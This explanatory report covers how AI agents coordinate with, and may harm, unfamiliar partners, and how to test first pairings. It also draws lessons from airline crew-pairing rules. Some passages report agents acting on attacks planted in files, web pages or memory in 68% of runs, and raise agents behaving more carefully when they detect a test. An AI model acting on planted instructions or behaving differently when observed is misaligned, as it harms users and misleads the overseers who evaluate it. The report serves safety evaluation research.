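Jha and colleagues had tried a similar combination without much success. Zhang and colleagues added a second task, in which the agent had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner's next move. Removing this task clearly lowered the agent's scores with partners it had never met.

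In the goal game, with both a new partner and new goal positions, the combined method scored about twice as high as Jha's. Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people each play one game with each of six kinds of agent. The combined agent scored significantly higher than the other five, and people found it less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. It had never trained in the two test kitchens, whereas the agents trained by varying only their partners had. The main drawback is that each agent needs about three billion training steps.

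State blocking, which Kang and colleagues published in May 2026, needs about a hundredth as many steps. It gets varied behaviour from partners by penalizing them for entering particular situations. If R is the ordinary reward and B is a set of blocked situations, a training partner receives:

R′ = R − α, if the next situation is in B
R′ = R, otherwise

The number α sets the size of the penalty. In practice, Kang and colleagues used a smoother version that also penalizes partners for coming close to a blocked situation. A partner penalized for using the left-hand corridor learns to go right, as if a wall blocked the left. The main agent trains partly with copies of itself and partly with these partners, without information about what is blocked. The program gradually blocks essential situations less often, because the main agent learns little from a partner that can't pick up a plate.

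The table shows average scores with partners from separate training runs. The "strongest earlier method" is the best of the varied-partner and varied-kitchen methods in the same comparison.

| Task | Self-play training | Strongest earlier method | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four destinations | 77 | 236 | 957 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 256 |
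| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 160 |

In the destination game, state blocking raised scores almost to the 982 that agents reach in self-play. The gains in the kitchens were smaller, and Kang and colleagues tuned their method separately for each task.

In tests with 40 people, state blocking produced the highest scores in all five kitchens. It also had the fewest collisions between cook and agent per delivery, which is closer to a safety measure than the number of soups. But dividing by deliveries mixes safety with speed. A pair with 12 collisions and 8 deliveries (1.5 per delivery) would look safer than a pair with 10 collisions and 5 deliveries (2 per delivery), even though it had more collisions.

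### Working out who the partner is

An agent can also try to identify its partner's strategy during the task and adapt to it. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents TALENTS, an agent that does this. The researchers recorded games from a varied population of players and trained a network to summarize each player's behaviour in a few numbers and use them to predict the player's next actions. They grouped similar summaries into strategies and trained TALENTS to respond to each.

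During play, TALENTS keeps a weight for each of K strategies, starting with equal weights. Each time the partner acts, it measures how badly each strategy c predicted the action, as a loss ℓ_c, and updates the weights in two steps:

v_c = w_c e^(−ηℓ_c), rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1
new w_c = (1 − α)v_c + α/K

The number η controls how quickly bad predictions lower a strategy's weight. The second step returns a little weight to every strategy. With four strategies and α = 0.04, no weight can fall below 1%, so the agent can recover quickly if its partner changes strategy. At each step, TALENTS plays its trained response to the strategy with the highest weight.

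In a study with 119 participants, each person played four-minute rounds with TALENTS, GAMMA and an ordinary population-trained agent. TALENTS achieved significantly higher team scores than both. With unfamiliar artificial partners, its lead depended on the kitchen:

| Kitchen | TALENTS | Stronger of the two alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 |
| Ring | 648 | 640 |
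| Forced Coordination | 57 | 79 |

These figures come from agents trained with the population the researchers considered most like human teams. TALENTS did worse in Forced Coordination, where the cooks have fixed jobs. The researchers think it trained with too many incompetent partners there and so got little practice making soup.

A mathematical guarantee limits how much worse the updating rule's predictions can be than those of the best strategies chosen in hindsight. If the partner changes strategy only a fixed number of times, the total shortfall over T steps grows roughly with √T, so the average shortfall per step shrinks with 1/√T. The guarantee is therefore weakest at the start of a pairing. It also limits only prediction errors, and a single wrong prediction could lead to serious harm.

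Ni and colleagues' method, from February 2026, trains several specialist agents and chooses between them. It first groups training partners by how well they play with each other. For partners from two training runs, A and B, similarity is their cross-play score divided by their self-play score:

s(A, B) = (J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)) ÷ (J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂))

A similarity of 1 means agents from different runs do as well together as agents from the same run. The researchers train one specialist for each group. During play, a network infers what the partner intends to do, such as fetch an onion, and the agent switches to the specialist whose group best fits those intentions.

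This method matched or beat a single population-trained agent in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the room. Ni and colleagues did not test it with people. The agent picks a specialist at random at the start of each game, before it has any evidence about its partner. This does little harm in a kitchen, but it is an incautious way to begin working with a new partner.

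### Partners who adapt too

Frozen training partners don't adapt to the agent as people do. If a person and an agent each try to follow the other, they can keep switching plans. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) trains agents for partners who adapt. It uses a kitchen with three possible salads, each requiring one ingredient from each cook.

The researchers begin with simple programs that each follow a fixed plan. They then train several adaptive agents to work with these programs, which teaches the agents to watch and follow. Next, they stop training the adaptive agents and train the main agent with them. The adaptive agents still respond to what their partner does, but they no longer learn, so they can't develop a private code with the main agent. Biswas and colleagues prove that such codes can't emerge if, among other conditions, the original programs contain none and each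 agent learns the best possible response to all its training partners.

The researchers tested the agents with adaptive partners from separate training runs. NestRL agents completed a salad in 82% of games, compared with 56% for the strongest alternative, PACE, which gets an extra reward for identifying its partner. PACE reached 83% when the researchers trained it the same way as NestRL, so most of the gain came from the training procedure. When partners could make only some of the salads, NestRL agents succeeded in 77% of games and the best alternative in 41%.

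The 25 people in the user study completed 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. The success rate also tended to rise over the five games of each round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE.

In the same study, agents that had trained together in the ordinary way succeeded in every game with each other but in only 18.75% of games with partners from other runs. Some pairs failed because the agents had learned to make different salads. But agents from different runs often failed even when both had learned the same one, presumably because each had come to rely on other arbitrary signals in training. A new operator and agent could likewise agree on the goal and still misread each other's next step.

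### A robot that was more helpful and more harmful

*Improving Human-Robot Teamwork in Urban Search and Rescue Through Episodic Memory* (Kim, van Zoelen and Neerincx, June 2026) shows the difference between a good score and a safe result most clearly. In the study, a person and a simulated robot had to free a victim buried under rocks. The robot could lift large rocks, while the person was weaker but better at anticipating rock falls. Each participant completed a practice round and then eight real rounds. The later rounds included a brown rock that could make the rescue impossible if the team handled it badly.

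Participants in earlier studies had written down 209 routines they had developed with the robot. Kim and colleagues trained a network to represent these routines and sorted them into five groups. They chose a simple group with the highest success rate and took its most typical routine, in which the robot picks up a large rock from the top of the pile and drops it to the right. They stored this routine in the robot's memory before it met each of 20 new participants, and compared the results with those of an earlier study in which the robot had started with no memory.

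| Round | Success without memory | Success with memory | Harm to victim without memory | Harm to victim with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 55% | 733 | 160 |
| 2 | 28.5% | 65% | 324 | 255 |
| 3 | 52.4% | 75% | 257 | 465 |
| 4 | 47.6% | 75% | 286 | 160 |
| 5 | 23.8% | 30% | 457 | 470 |
| 6 | 4.7% | 15% | 476 | 520 |
| 7 | 23.8% | 5% | 310 | 880 |
| 8 | 25% | 10% | 535 | 1,190 |
| Average | 25.7% | 41.3% | 422 | 513 |

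The memory helped most in the first round, when people were still unfamiliar with the environment. Success there rose from zero to 55%, and harm fell by 78%. Over all eight rounds, the robot with memory rescued more victims and took 283 seconds less on average, but average harm was 21% higher.

Most of that increase came from the last two rounds. Excluding those rounds, average harm would have been lower with the memory (338) than without it (422). Kim and colleagues think the robot set off rock falls when it moved large rocks. The stored routine also did not account for the brown rock. So the memory made the first round safer, but it seems to have made the robot more dangerous once the routine no longer suited the situation.

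The robot's memory held nothing about the person it was working with. The robot used the same routine with every participant, and that routine involved no action by the person. The memory therefore probably reduced task novelty more than partner novelty. The comparison between the two robots is also fairly weak, because the researchers did not assign people to them at random and tested only 20 students, in a simulation.

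A developer who considered the harm figures might have chosen different memories for the robot. In the earlier data, the group of routines with the highest success rate (42%) had slightly more harm than average, and the group with the least harm had the lowest success rate (17%).

Across the eight rounds, the memory raised the chance of success by 15.6 percentage points but added about 90 units of harm per round. It was an improvement overall only if one more rescue matters at least as much as avoiding about 580 units of harm (90 ÷ 0.156). The study's scores don't determine how much a rescue matters, so a developer would have to decide.

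### Penalizing harm

The simplest safety objective subtracts harm from the team's score. If H(π, p) is the harm that agent π causes with partner p, and λ is the number of points that each unit of harm costs, the agent would maximize:

J_safe(π) = E_{p∼P}[S(π, p) − λH(π, p)]

Choosing λ means deciding explicitly, before training, how to weigh rescues against harm. If λ is too low, the agent will accept harm for a slightly better score. If it is too high, the agent may learn to do nothing, because it can avoid causing rock falls by never touching a rock.

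An agent with low average harm can also be dangerous with a particular partner. If it causes no harm with 99 training partners and 500 units with the hundredth, its average is five units. A stricter objective would maximize the score while keeping the harm H(π, p) below a fixed limit for every partner in the population. The limit would still apply only to partners like those in training.

Kang and colleagues explain that researchers already penalise unsafe situations in other kinds of reinforcement learning. The penalties in their state-blocking method instead push training partners to behave in varied ways, and they leave the main agent's reward unchanged. Like the other partner-training methods described here, state blocking aims at task success. A natural next step would be to combine a harm penalty with a varied population of partners.

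A harm penalty still assumes that the developer knows what counts as harm to each partner. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) points out that the vast majority of work on ad hoc teamwork gives the agent and all its teammates the same reward. A new operator may have a limit the agent has never encountered, such as a folder it must not touch. Training with thousands of partners who all share its reward won't teach an agent to look for such limits.

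### Caution while the partner is unknown

An agent can be cautious with a new partner without scoring lower. In Ni and colleagues' signalling game, Bob can bail out for zero points instead of risking a point on a guess, and he sees the true number after the round either way. Suppose each of Alice's four signals stands for a different number and Bob initially considers every code equally likely. If he bails out whenever he sees a signal he doesn't yet know, he will do so only about three times in 16 rounds, because he can work out the fourth signal by elimination. He scores about 13 and never guesses wrongly. If he guesses from the first round, he scores about 12 and makes two wrong guesses on average.

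Bob does well because he can learn without acting, but an agent with a new operator often has to carry out an instruction or ask about it to find out whether it understood.

NestRL's training produced some caution without a separate safety term. The adaptive agents learned to delay steps they couldn't undo until their partner had shown which salad it was making. They committed to a salad after their partner in 85.5% of games, typically five steps later. When partners could make only some of the salads, the agents committed second in 94% of games, typically 16 steps later. Waiting helped because committing to the wrong salad could waste the whole game. The same kind of training might teach an agent to wait before a harmful action, if the harm counted against its score.

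Two cautious partners can also get stuck. The alternative agents in Biswas and colleagues' study committed first in only 23% to 46% of games with partners that tended to wait, which led to deadlocks. The main NestRL agent learned to go first in about 80% of these games. When it lacked information about what its partner could make, it would pick up one ingredient and hold it to see how the partner reacted. This is a low-risk form of grounding, because the agent can still change its plan before the choice matters.

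### Asking before irreversible steps

An agent should ask when the expected cost of a misunderstanding exceeds the cost of the question. Let c be the chance that the agent has understood correctly, G the gain from a right action, L the loss from a wrong one and k the cost of asking. Acting at once is worth cG − (1 − c)L on average. If the answer removes all doubt, asking is worth G − k. Asking is therefore better when:

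(1 − c)(G + L) > k

In the cat-and-dog game, a right guess earns 10 points, a wrong guess loses 10 and showing the animal loses 3, so the agents should show the animal if the chance of a misunderstanding is above 15%. If a wrong guess lost 1,000 points, they should show it if the chance is above 0.3%.

Partners that trained together share a code, so c is 1 and asking a question only loses points. With a stranger who is equally likely to use either code, c is one half and asking is clearly worthwhile. An agent could learn to tell these cases apart if its training included both unfamiliar partners and heavily penalized mistakes. Training would also have to include partners who sometimes answer carelessly, because asking doesn't prevent mistakes if the operator approves whatever the agent proposes.

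Developers can add checks that run while a language-model agent is working. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Ok, 2026) describes a method in which an agent stops before each action that would change something. The agent predicts the action's intended effect, lists specific ways it could be wrong, and tests each one using what it already knows or can find out without changing anything. It acts only if none of the objections holds up. On difficult tasks in AppWorld, a test of agents that use apps on a person's behalf, the method's success rate was 14.9 percentage points higher than the strongest alternative's when the model could reason at length, and 25.2 points higher when it couldn't.

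Oh and Ok designed the procedure for instructions that leave out important details, a common problem with a new operator. The procedure adds checks but does not train the agent, and the result is a success rate, which does not measure harm. The extra predictions and tests also delay each action they apply to.

Another design leaves the decision to a person when the agent is unsure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sketches a loop in which an agent proposes an action, a model predicts the consequences, and a separate checker estimates the risk. If the action would break a firm rule, the program substitutes a safe one. If the risk is uncertain, it asks a person. Otherwise, it lets the agent proceed. The program could treat an unfamiliar partner as a source of uncertainty, so that it asks more often at first.

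Developers have to train agents to ask people for help or confirmation in settings where mistakes do no damage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, advises developers to train agents that use websites only on copies of the sites, because agents explore by trying actions nobody anticipated. It leaves human confirmation of risky actions to a separate safety system that runs once the agent is in use. This protects real accounts, but an agent that never meets a person in training gets no practice at deciding when to ask one. Developers could add simulated operators to the copied sites, including some with unusual habits or unstated limits.

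### The cost in speed

Learning about a partner takes time the agent could spend working. *RECOLLAB* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) measured this tradeoff in *Overcooked* with five types of partner. The agent observed its partner during an opening period, a language model identified the partner's type, and the agent then switched to a policy trained for that type. A longer opening period made the identification more stable but left less time to benefit from it.

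The loss can be large even when the identification is good. In one small kitchen, a simple statistical classifier identified the partner correctly 96% of the time, but its team scored only 130 points, compared with 188 when the agent was told the partner's type. Most of this 31% loss probably came from the opening period, since so few identifications were wrong. The language model was right 92% of the time in the same kitchen, and its team scored 121.

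That is a large loss in a short game. If an operator keeps the same agent for months, a slow first session is a tiny part of their work together and may be well worth it. An agent that is paired with a new operator for every task, or keeps no record of the last one, has to start slowly each time. A developer could reduce the delay by making the agent cautious only about actions it can't undo and letting it do everything else at normal speed.

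## How can first-contact reliability be tested before deployment?

A developer who has trained an agent to work with strangers still has to test how often it causes harm when working with them. The test requires partners the agent has never met, tasks on which a misunderstanding could do damage, and enough first pairings to reveal rare failures. Existing tools meet some of these requirements, but most measure scores rather than harm.

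### Choosing test partners

An agent can seem good with strangers because the strangers resemble its training partners. This happens easily when researchers create both groups by the same method. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, present a toolkit that creates test partners with varied preferences instead. Each partner is trained with this reward:

r_w = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here r is the ordinary task reward, φ₁ records whether a particular event, such as someone picking up a plate, has happened, and w₁ sets how much that event adds to or subtracts from the partner's reward. For each partner, the toolkit also trains a "best response", an agent that learns to play as well as possible with that partner alone.

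Two partners can behave differently but require the same response from an agent, so testing the agent with both adds little. The toolkit therefore selects partners that differ in how the agent should best respond to them. For two partners, the diversity score is 1 − s², where s is the similarity between the best responses to each, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is zero when the best responses are the same.

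The final score compares the tested agent π with each partner's best response:

BR-Prox(π, p) = J(π, p) ÷ J(BR(p), p)

If an agent earns 60 points with a clumsy partner, and the best response to that partner earns 80, the agent scores 0.75. This avoids penalizing the agent for its partner's lack of skill.

Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods by how well their agents played *Overcooked* with people, then checked which artificial partners produced the same ranking. In one kitchen, the toolkit's partners reproduced it exactly. Programs that imitate people did less well (a rank correlation of 0.60), and self-play agents barely reproduced it at all (0.10). In another kitchen, the correlations were 0.90 for both the toolkit's partners and the imitation programs, and 0.70 for self-play agents. Five methods and two kitchens are a small sample, but the choice of test partners clearly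 can change which agent looks best.

The toolkit averages scores using the interquartile mean, which is a problem for safety because it drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results. An agent that scores 0.9 with 15 partners and zero with five others would score 0.9 overall. Dropping the extremes makes the average more stable, but it leaves out the five partners a safety tester most needs to know about. The toolkit also depends on designers to list the relevant events, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list them all.

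Developers can also write tests by hand for particular kinds of unfamiliar partner. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) did this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* after trying *Overcooked* agents with real people, whose behaviour varied so much that only a huge sample would have given clear results. Each of their tests, modelled on unit tests in software engineering, puts the agent in a situation where the right action is obvious. In one, the partner insists on delivering a soup and the agent has to get out of the way. In another, the partner stops moving and the agent has to take over its work.

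None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65% on the tests. Agents trained from more varied starting situations passed more tests but earned less reward, an improvement that average reward had hidden. Knott and colleagues point out that even a perfect score would not prove that an agent is robust, since designers can only test for problems they have thought of.

### Contests with hidden partners

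Contest organisers can hide the test partners from developers as well as from their agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes a test suite in which agents already know the environment but play with unfamiliar programs, which isolates the effect of new partners. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition that used four of the suite's environments. The organisers trained players with particular habits, such as one that cleaned a shared area only while others were cleaning it. Some scenarios placed a few of these players in a group of the entrant's agents, while others placed a few of the entrant's agents in a group of these players. Eight of the 23 finalists beat the best existing agents across 51 hidden scenarios.

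But a high score was not good evidence of cooperation with strangers. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner used hard-coded rules tailored to particular environments, and that the top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that did not require cooperation. Some lower-ranked agents seemed better at cooperating.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest for language-model agents. The tasks included haggling over prices, deciding whether to join a strike, and agreeing on a pub. All 25 teams built on the same small model, Gemma 2, which is much weaker than current models. The agents' average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1.

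Several participants said their agents had scored much higher during development than in the final round, which changed both the scenarios and the other players. The drop could have come from either change. Smith and colleagues suspect that teams had fitted their agents too closely to the development scenarios. The organisers could have tested how much the new players mattered by running the old scenarios with new players and the new scenarios with old ones.

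Software released in March 2026 makes such swaps easier. Trained policies, language models and people normally need different inputs, so researchers have struggled to test them in the same game. *MOSAIC* (Mousa, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that gives all three the same basic commands and starts each game from a shared random seed. A tester could replace a language-model teammate with a person without changing the rest of the set-up. Mousa and colleagues report how well the software runs but do not test whether mixed teams are safe.

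### Isolating the effect of the partner

An agent that fails with a new partner might also have failed alone or with a familiar partner. Testers can find out only by rerunning the test with a different partner or a changed connection between the two. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent language-model systems and found that most lack this kind of comparison. Twenty-one works examined failures that a single agent could also have, but only six of them tested a single agent. Thirty-six works needed a comparison that kept the same team but changed the relation between its members, for instance by removing a line of communication, and twelve of them included one. Some works belong to both groups.

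These evaluations also tend to begin after first contact. In 42 of the 44 works, the same agents took part throughout, and the other two only let a system create more agents under the same administrator. Most began with trust relationships already in place, so they provide little evidence about how agents deal with a newcomer. Yang and colleagues recommend testing independently managed agents from the moment they discover each other until one leaves.

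Thirteen of the works calculate an attack success rate, but they differ on what counts as an attempt or a success, so their rates do not all measure the same thing. Harm per first pairing would be just as ambiguous unless the tester stated whether a pairing meant one action, one task or a whole session.

A crossed design, which tests every combination of two factors, can show whether safety depends on the combination. *AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, July 2026) used this design to test five language models in four agent frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and permissions. Each of the 20 combinations attempted the same 328 office tasks once, for a total of 6,560 runs. Every task contained one planted attack, for example in a file, a web page or the agent's memory. The researchers counted a run as unsafe if the agent attempted or carried out an action they had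 defined as prohibited.

The agents were unsafe in 4,461 runs (68.0%) but still finished the task in 4,344 of them. A tester who checked only whether the task was finished would have missed nearly all the unsafe behaviour.

Safety depended partly on the combination of model and framework. Excluding runs in which the agent may never have encountered the attack, OpenClaw had the lowest unsafe rate with three models and Hermes with the other two. The safest model, however, was Qwen3.7-Plus in all four frameworks. It was still unsafe in 58.0% to 63.9% of the included runs. Each combination was tested on each task only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between frameworks.

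The study did not compare new pairs with practised ones, because a framework and a model are parts of one agent rather than two partners, and every run started in a fresh environment. Testers could use the same layout for first pairings, with agents in the rows and partners in the columns, as in a cross-play matrix, and record harm in each cell.

### How many first pairings are enough?

Filling in such a matrix takes a lot of runs, because twenty agents make 20 × 19 = 380 ordered mixed pairs. The order matters because some pairs in the maze study did much better when a particular agent spoke first.

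A tester judging a pair by its clean record is in the same position as an operator judging an agent by a run of successes. The 95% upper bound on the rate of harm, p, is the rate that would produce n harmless first pairings in a row only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Showing that the rate of harm is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 harmless first pairings for each pair, or 1.14 million for all 380 pairs. A single harmful result would raise the number needed for that pair to about 4,700.

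Even then, some dangerous pairs would pass by luck. If every pair had a true harm rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, about 19 of the 380 would complete 3,000 first pairings without harm.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same arithmetic to eight existing test suites, most of them sets of prompts for a single model. The largest has 2,100 items, so a run with no harms would show only that the harm rate is below about 1 in 700. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100 takes 299 trials without a harm, and seven of the eight suites are large enough for that.

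### Why partners matter more than repeats

A developer usually wants to know how safe an agent will be with partners it hasn't met, and repeating a test with the same partners doesn't answer that question. Suppose one partner in 100 uses a convention that always makes the agent delete the wrong file, and the other 99 cause no trouble. The agent will cause harm in 1% of its first pairings. If a tester picks 20 partners at random, there is an 82% chance that none of them uses the dangerous convention. Testing each of those partners 150 times, for a total of 3,000 trials, doesn't change that chance. If the tester instead tries 3,000 different partners once each, the problem is almost certain to appear.

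In less extreme cases, repeats provide some information, but less than the same number of new partners. Kaur uses a standard correction called the design effect. If each partner takes part in m trials, and ρ is the correlation between trials with the same partner, then:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

This table shows 3,000 harmless trials divided among different numbers of partners, with ρ set at 0.1 for illustration.

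| Partners | Trials with each | Effective sample size | Approximate upper bound on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300 | 10 | 1,579 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 30 | 769 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 150 | 189 | 1.6% |

Kaur cautions that the correction is approximate, and recommends a statistical model of the correlation for exact bounds.

Partners also have to be independent of each other. A tester could give one language model 3,000 different names and personalities, but they would share most of its behavior. If a developer tested an agent with 40 independent models and saw no harm, the upper bound on the chance of harm with another model of the same sort would still be about 7%.

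The 3/n rule also assumes that the tester draws partners at random from those the agent will meet in use. *ZSC-Eval* instead picks partners that call for different responses, which is a good way to find failures but can't show how often the agent would fail in ordinary use. Testers can estimate that rate from a random sample, though it may miss rare and dangerous partners. A careful developer would therefore use both methods and report the results separately.

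More demanding tests can reduce the number of trials. Let q₁ be the chance that a test produces harm if the agent is dangerous, and q₀ the chance if its risk is acceptable. A harmless result then multiplies the odds that the agent is dangerous by:

(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one harmless result cuts those odds to a ninth. Kaur calculates that getting the same evidence from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them if the two rates were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. A demanding test for first pairings might use a partner who follows the opposite of the convention the agent expects, or who gives an instruction with two plausible meanings.

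The tester has to measure q₁ by running the test on an agent already known to be dangerous. Without that check, a harmless result may only mean that the test was too easy. The result is also weaker evidence if the agent can tell it is being tested and becomes more careful.

### Separating new partners from new tasks

Researchers could test the first-pairing hypothesis directly by pairing new and known partners on new and known tasks, then counting harmful incidents in each of the four conditions. The rates in this table are invented.

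| | Known task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Known partner | 0.5% | 1% |
| New partner | 1% | 3% |

The new partner adds 0.5 percentage points of risk on a known task and 2 points on a new one, so each kind of novelty increases the risk added by the other. A study that compared only the top left and bottom right cells would find a sixfold increase in harm but could not show how much came from the partner.

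Language-model agents suit this design because researchers can control what they remember. Suppose agents A and B practise 20 tasks together, while C and D practise the same 20. The researchers save all four agents with their memories, then test A with B and C with D as known partners, and A with D and C with B as new ones. The same four agents appear in both conditions with the same amount of practice, so neither skill nor experience can explain a difference in harm.

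Deleting an agent's memory would be a poorer test because the agent would forget both its partner and anything it had learned about the task. The test would again mix the effects of an unfamiliar partner with those of an unfamiliar task.

Half of the test tasks should be of a kind the agents have practised, and half of a kind they haven't. Other groups should practise the second kind instead, in case one kind is harder. Researchers can restore the saved copies after each trial, so A and D can meet for the first time as often as necessary. Repeating the trial gives a precise estimate for A and D, but researchers still need many different groups of agents to draw conclusions about new partners in general.

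Researchers should define harm before the test starts and measure it separately from task success. Like Zhou and colleagues, they could use fake credentials and isolated copies of files, and count prohibited attempts even if nothing is damaged. Attempts are more common than completed harm, so counting them should make differences between the conditions easier to detect.

The study would still have to be large. Kaur calculates that a comparison needs about 4,670 independent trials in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harm from 1% to 0.5%. Four groups of that size would need almost 19,000 trials. Researchers could reduce the number by choosing tasks on which a misunderstanding is likely to cause harm, but the rates would then apply only to such tasks. They could also let some pairs practise for 100 tasks before the test instead of 20, to look for signs that agents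 check a long-standing partner less carefully.

### People and simulated users

A person can meet a particular agent for the first time only once, because their memory can't be reset. Bounding the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 people who had never used the agent. Anyone who had used an earlier version would already be partly familiar with it.

Researchers can still separate the effects of a new partner from those of a new task by assigning people to groups at random. One group would practise a task with the agent, and another would practise it for as long with a different agent. Both groups would then do that task with the first agent, which would be new only to the second group. A third and fourth group could train in the same way but then be tested on a task that neither had practised.

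Simulated users, programs that play the part of a human operator, are a convenient alternative to real operators because testers can reset them, but evidence from *Overcooked* suggests using them with caution. Wang and colleagues argue that programs trained to copy human play may not fully reproduce people's behaviour. In one of their two kitchens, agents ranked quite differently when paired with such programs than with real people. Knott and colleagues add that people change their behaviour once they start working with an agent, so recordings made beforehand can't show how they will react to that agent.

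A simulated user can make an agent look either worse or better than it is. The cooking agents trained through self-play did worse with a program that imitated people than with real people, who learned to stay out of their way. A language model playing the operator may instead make an agent look better. It has probably learned many of the same conventions as the agent from similar text, and it may write clearer instructions than a hurried person would. The shared conventions and clearer instructions would both hide misunderstandings that occur with real users.

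Simulated users are more useful for finding failures than for estimating how often they happen. A developer could run thousands of simulated first sessions, then repeat the most worrying scenarios with real newcomers to check whether the same mistakes appear. Estimating the failure rate requires a random sample of real newcomers, and even 300 harmless first sessions would show only that harm occurs in fewer than about 1 in 100.

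## What rules and routines protect a new pairing?

Airlines put strangers in the same cockpit every day, and almost all of those flights end safely, although new crews made up a surprisingly large share of the accidents the NTSB reviewed. Airlines mainly do this by teaching every pilot the same procedures. *Standard Operating Procedures for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2000), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that good coordination depends on a crew sharing a mental model of each task, and that standard procedures are the basis of that model. Two pilots who have never met therefore already share conventions, which a pair of self-play agents would have to invent.

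### Callouts and briefings

A callout is a fixed phrase that a pilot says at a fixed point in the flight. During takeoff, for example, the pilot who isn't flying calls "V1" at the speed beyond which it is generally too late to stop, and "rotate" when it is time to raise the nose. Code7700, a website for pilots, points out that standard callouts let a pilot anticipate each call and notice if one is missing. A pilot can therefore treat a missed call as a warning, even from someone they have never flown with. Under the site's sample manual, *GAC Standard Callouts*, a pilot who notices a missed callout can make it or ask the other pilot, "callout?"

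Callouts are the same on every flight, so the captain also gives a briefing before departure. It typically covers who will fly, the planned route, the day's hazards and what each pilot will do if something fails.

Some evidence suggests that these early conversations matter. Zijlstra, Waller and Phillips (2012), in *Setting the Tone*, observed 18 pairs of licensed pilots as they spent 15 to 20 minutes preparing for their first simulated flight together. The way each pair talked predicted how well it later performed. Ginnett, in *Behavioral Characteristics of Effective Crew Leaders*, studied captains on ordinary flights and found that the effective ones formed and led their crews in similar ways. Neither study shows that a better briefing causes better flying, because good pilots may do both well. The pilots in the simulator had also never flown in a two-person crew, so they were new to the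 job as well as to each other.

### The rule against two newcomers

Standard procedures offer less protection when neither pilot has much practice in the aircraft. On 15 November 1987, a Continental Airlines DC-9 crashed while taking off from Denver in a snowstorm, killing 28 of the 82 people on board. The two pilots were on the first day of their trip together. According to the NTSB's *Continental Airlines, Inc., Flight 1713* (1987), the captain had about 12,000 flight hours but only 166 as a DC-9 pilot, 33 of them as captain. The first officer had 36 hours in the DC-9 and no other jet experience.

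The plane had waited 27 minutes in the snow after deicing, long enough for a thin layer of ice to form on the wings. The first officer, who had not flown for 24 days, then raised the nose about twice as fast as recommended. NTSB (1988) concluded that pairing these two pilots was a factor in the accident. A more experienced DC-9 captain might have noticed the rapid movement and blocked the controls. The NTSB asked the FAA to ban such pairings.

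In a second accident, in New York in 1989, a first officer was making his first unsupervised airline takeoff in a Boeing 737 after 39 days without flying. Flight Safety Foundation's *When A Rejected Takeoff Goes Bad* (1991) reports that the captain took over during the takeoff run and tried to stop, but the plane overran the runway and two passengers died.

The FAA issued voluntary guidance in 1988 and replaced it with a binding rule in 1995. The FAA's *Pilot Operating and Experience Requirements* (1995) contains the rule, 14 CFR 121.438, which has two main parts. At least one of the two pilots must have 75 hours of airline flying in that type of aircraft. If the first officer has fewer than 100 hours in that position on the type, the captain must make every takeoff and landing in difficult conditions, such as snow on the runway, poor visibility or a crosswind above 15 knots. The second part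 does not apply if the captain is a check pilot, who is qualified to supervise others.

This table applies the rule, and the stricter version the NTSB wanted, to the Denver crew.

| Limit | Flight 1713 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FAA: one pilot must have 75 hours on the type, in either position | Captain had 166 | Pairing allowed |
| NTSB: two pilots with under 100 hours in their own positions must not fly together | Captain had 33, first officer 36 | Pairing banned |
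| FAA: a first officer with under 100 hours must not take off in snow or poor visibility | First officer had 36, in snow | Captain must fly the takeoff |

The 75-hour rule would therefore have allowed the crew whose accident helped prompt it to fly together. The FAA counted hours in either seat because it considered total experience in the aircraft more important than experience in a particular seat. The limit on takeoffs would have required the captain to fly the takeoff, but there would still have been ice on the wings.

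The 75-hour limit addresses inexperience with the aircraft, so two pilots who have never met may fly together on any route as long as one of them knows the aircraft. Airlines can also apply for an exemption when they are new, add an unfamiliar type of aircraft or open a new base, which are the times when both pilots are most likely to be inexperienced.

It would be hard to show that the rule has worked, because accidents of this kind are rare. The FAA identified two in ten years, expected two more in the next ten without the rule, and assumed the rule would prevent at least one. At a rate of two per decade, there is about a 14% chance of a decade with none even if the rule does nothing.

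### Teaching strangers to object

In response to its 1994 findings about new crews, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994) called for better checklists for taxiing, compulsory teamwork training, simulator practice in challenging a colleague's mistakes, more of that practice during a pilot's first supervised flights, and education about fatigue. None of its five recommendations asked airlines to keep pilots in fixed pairs.

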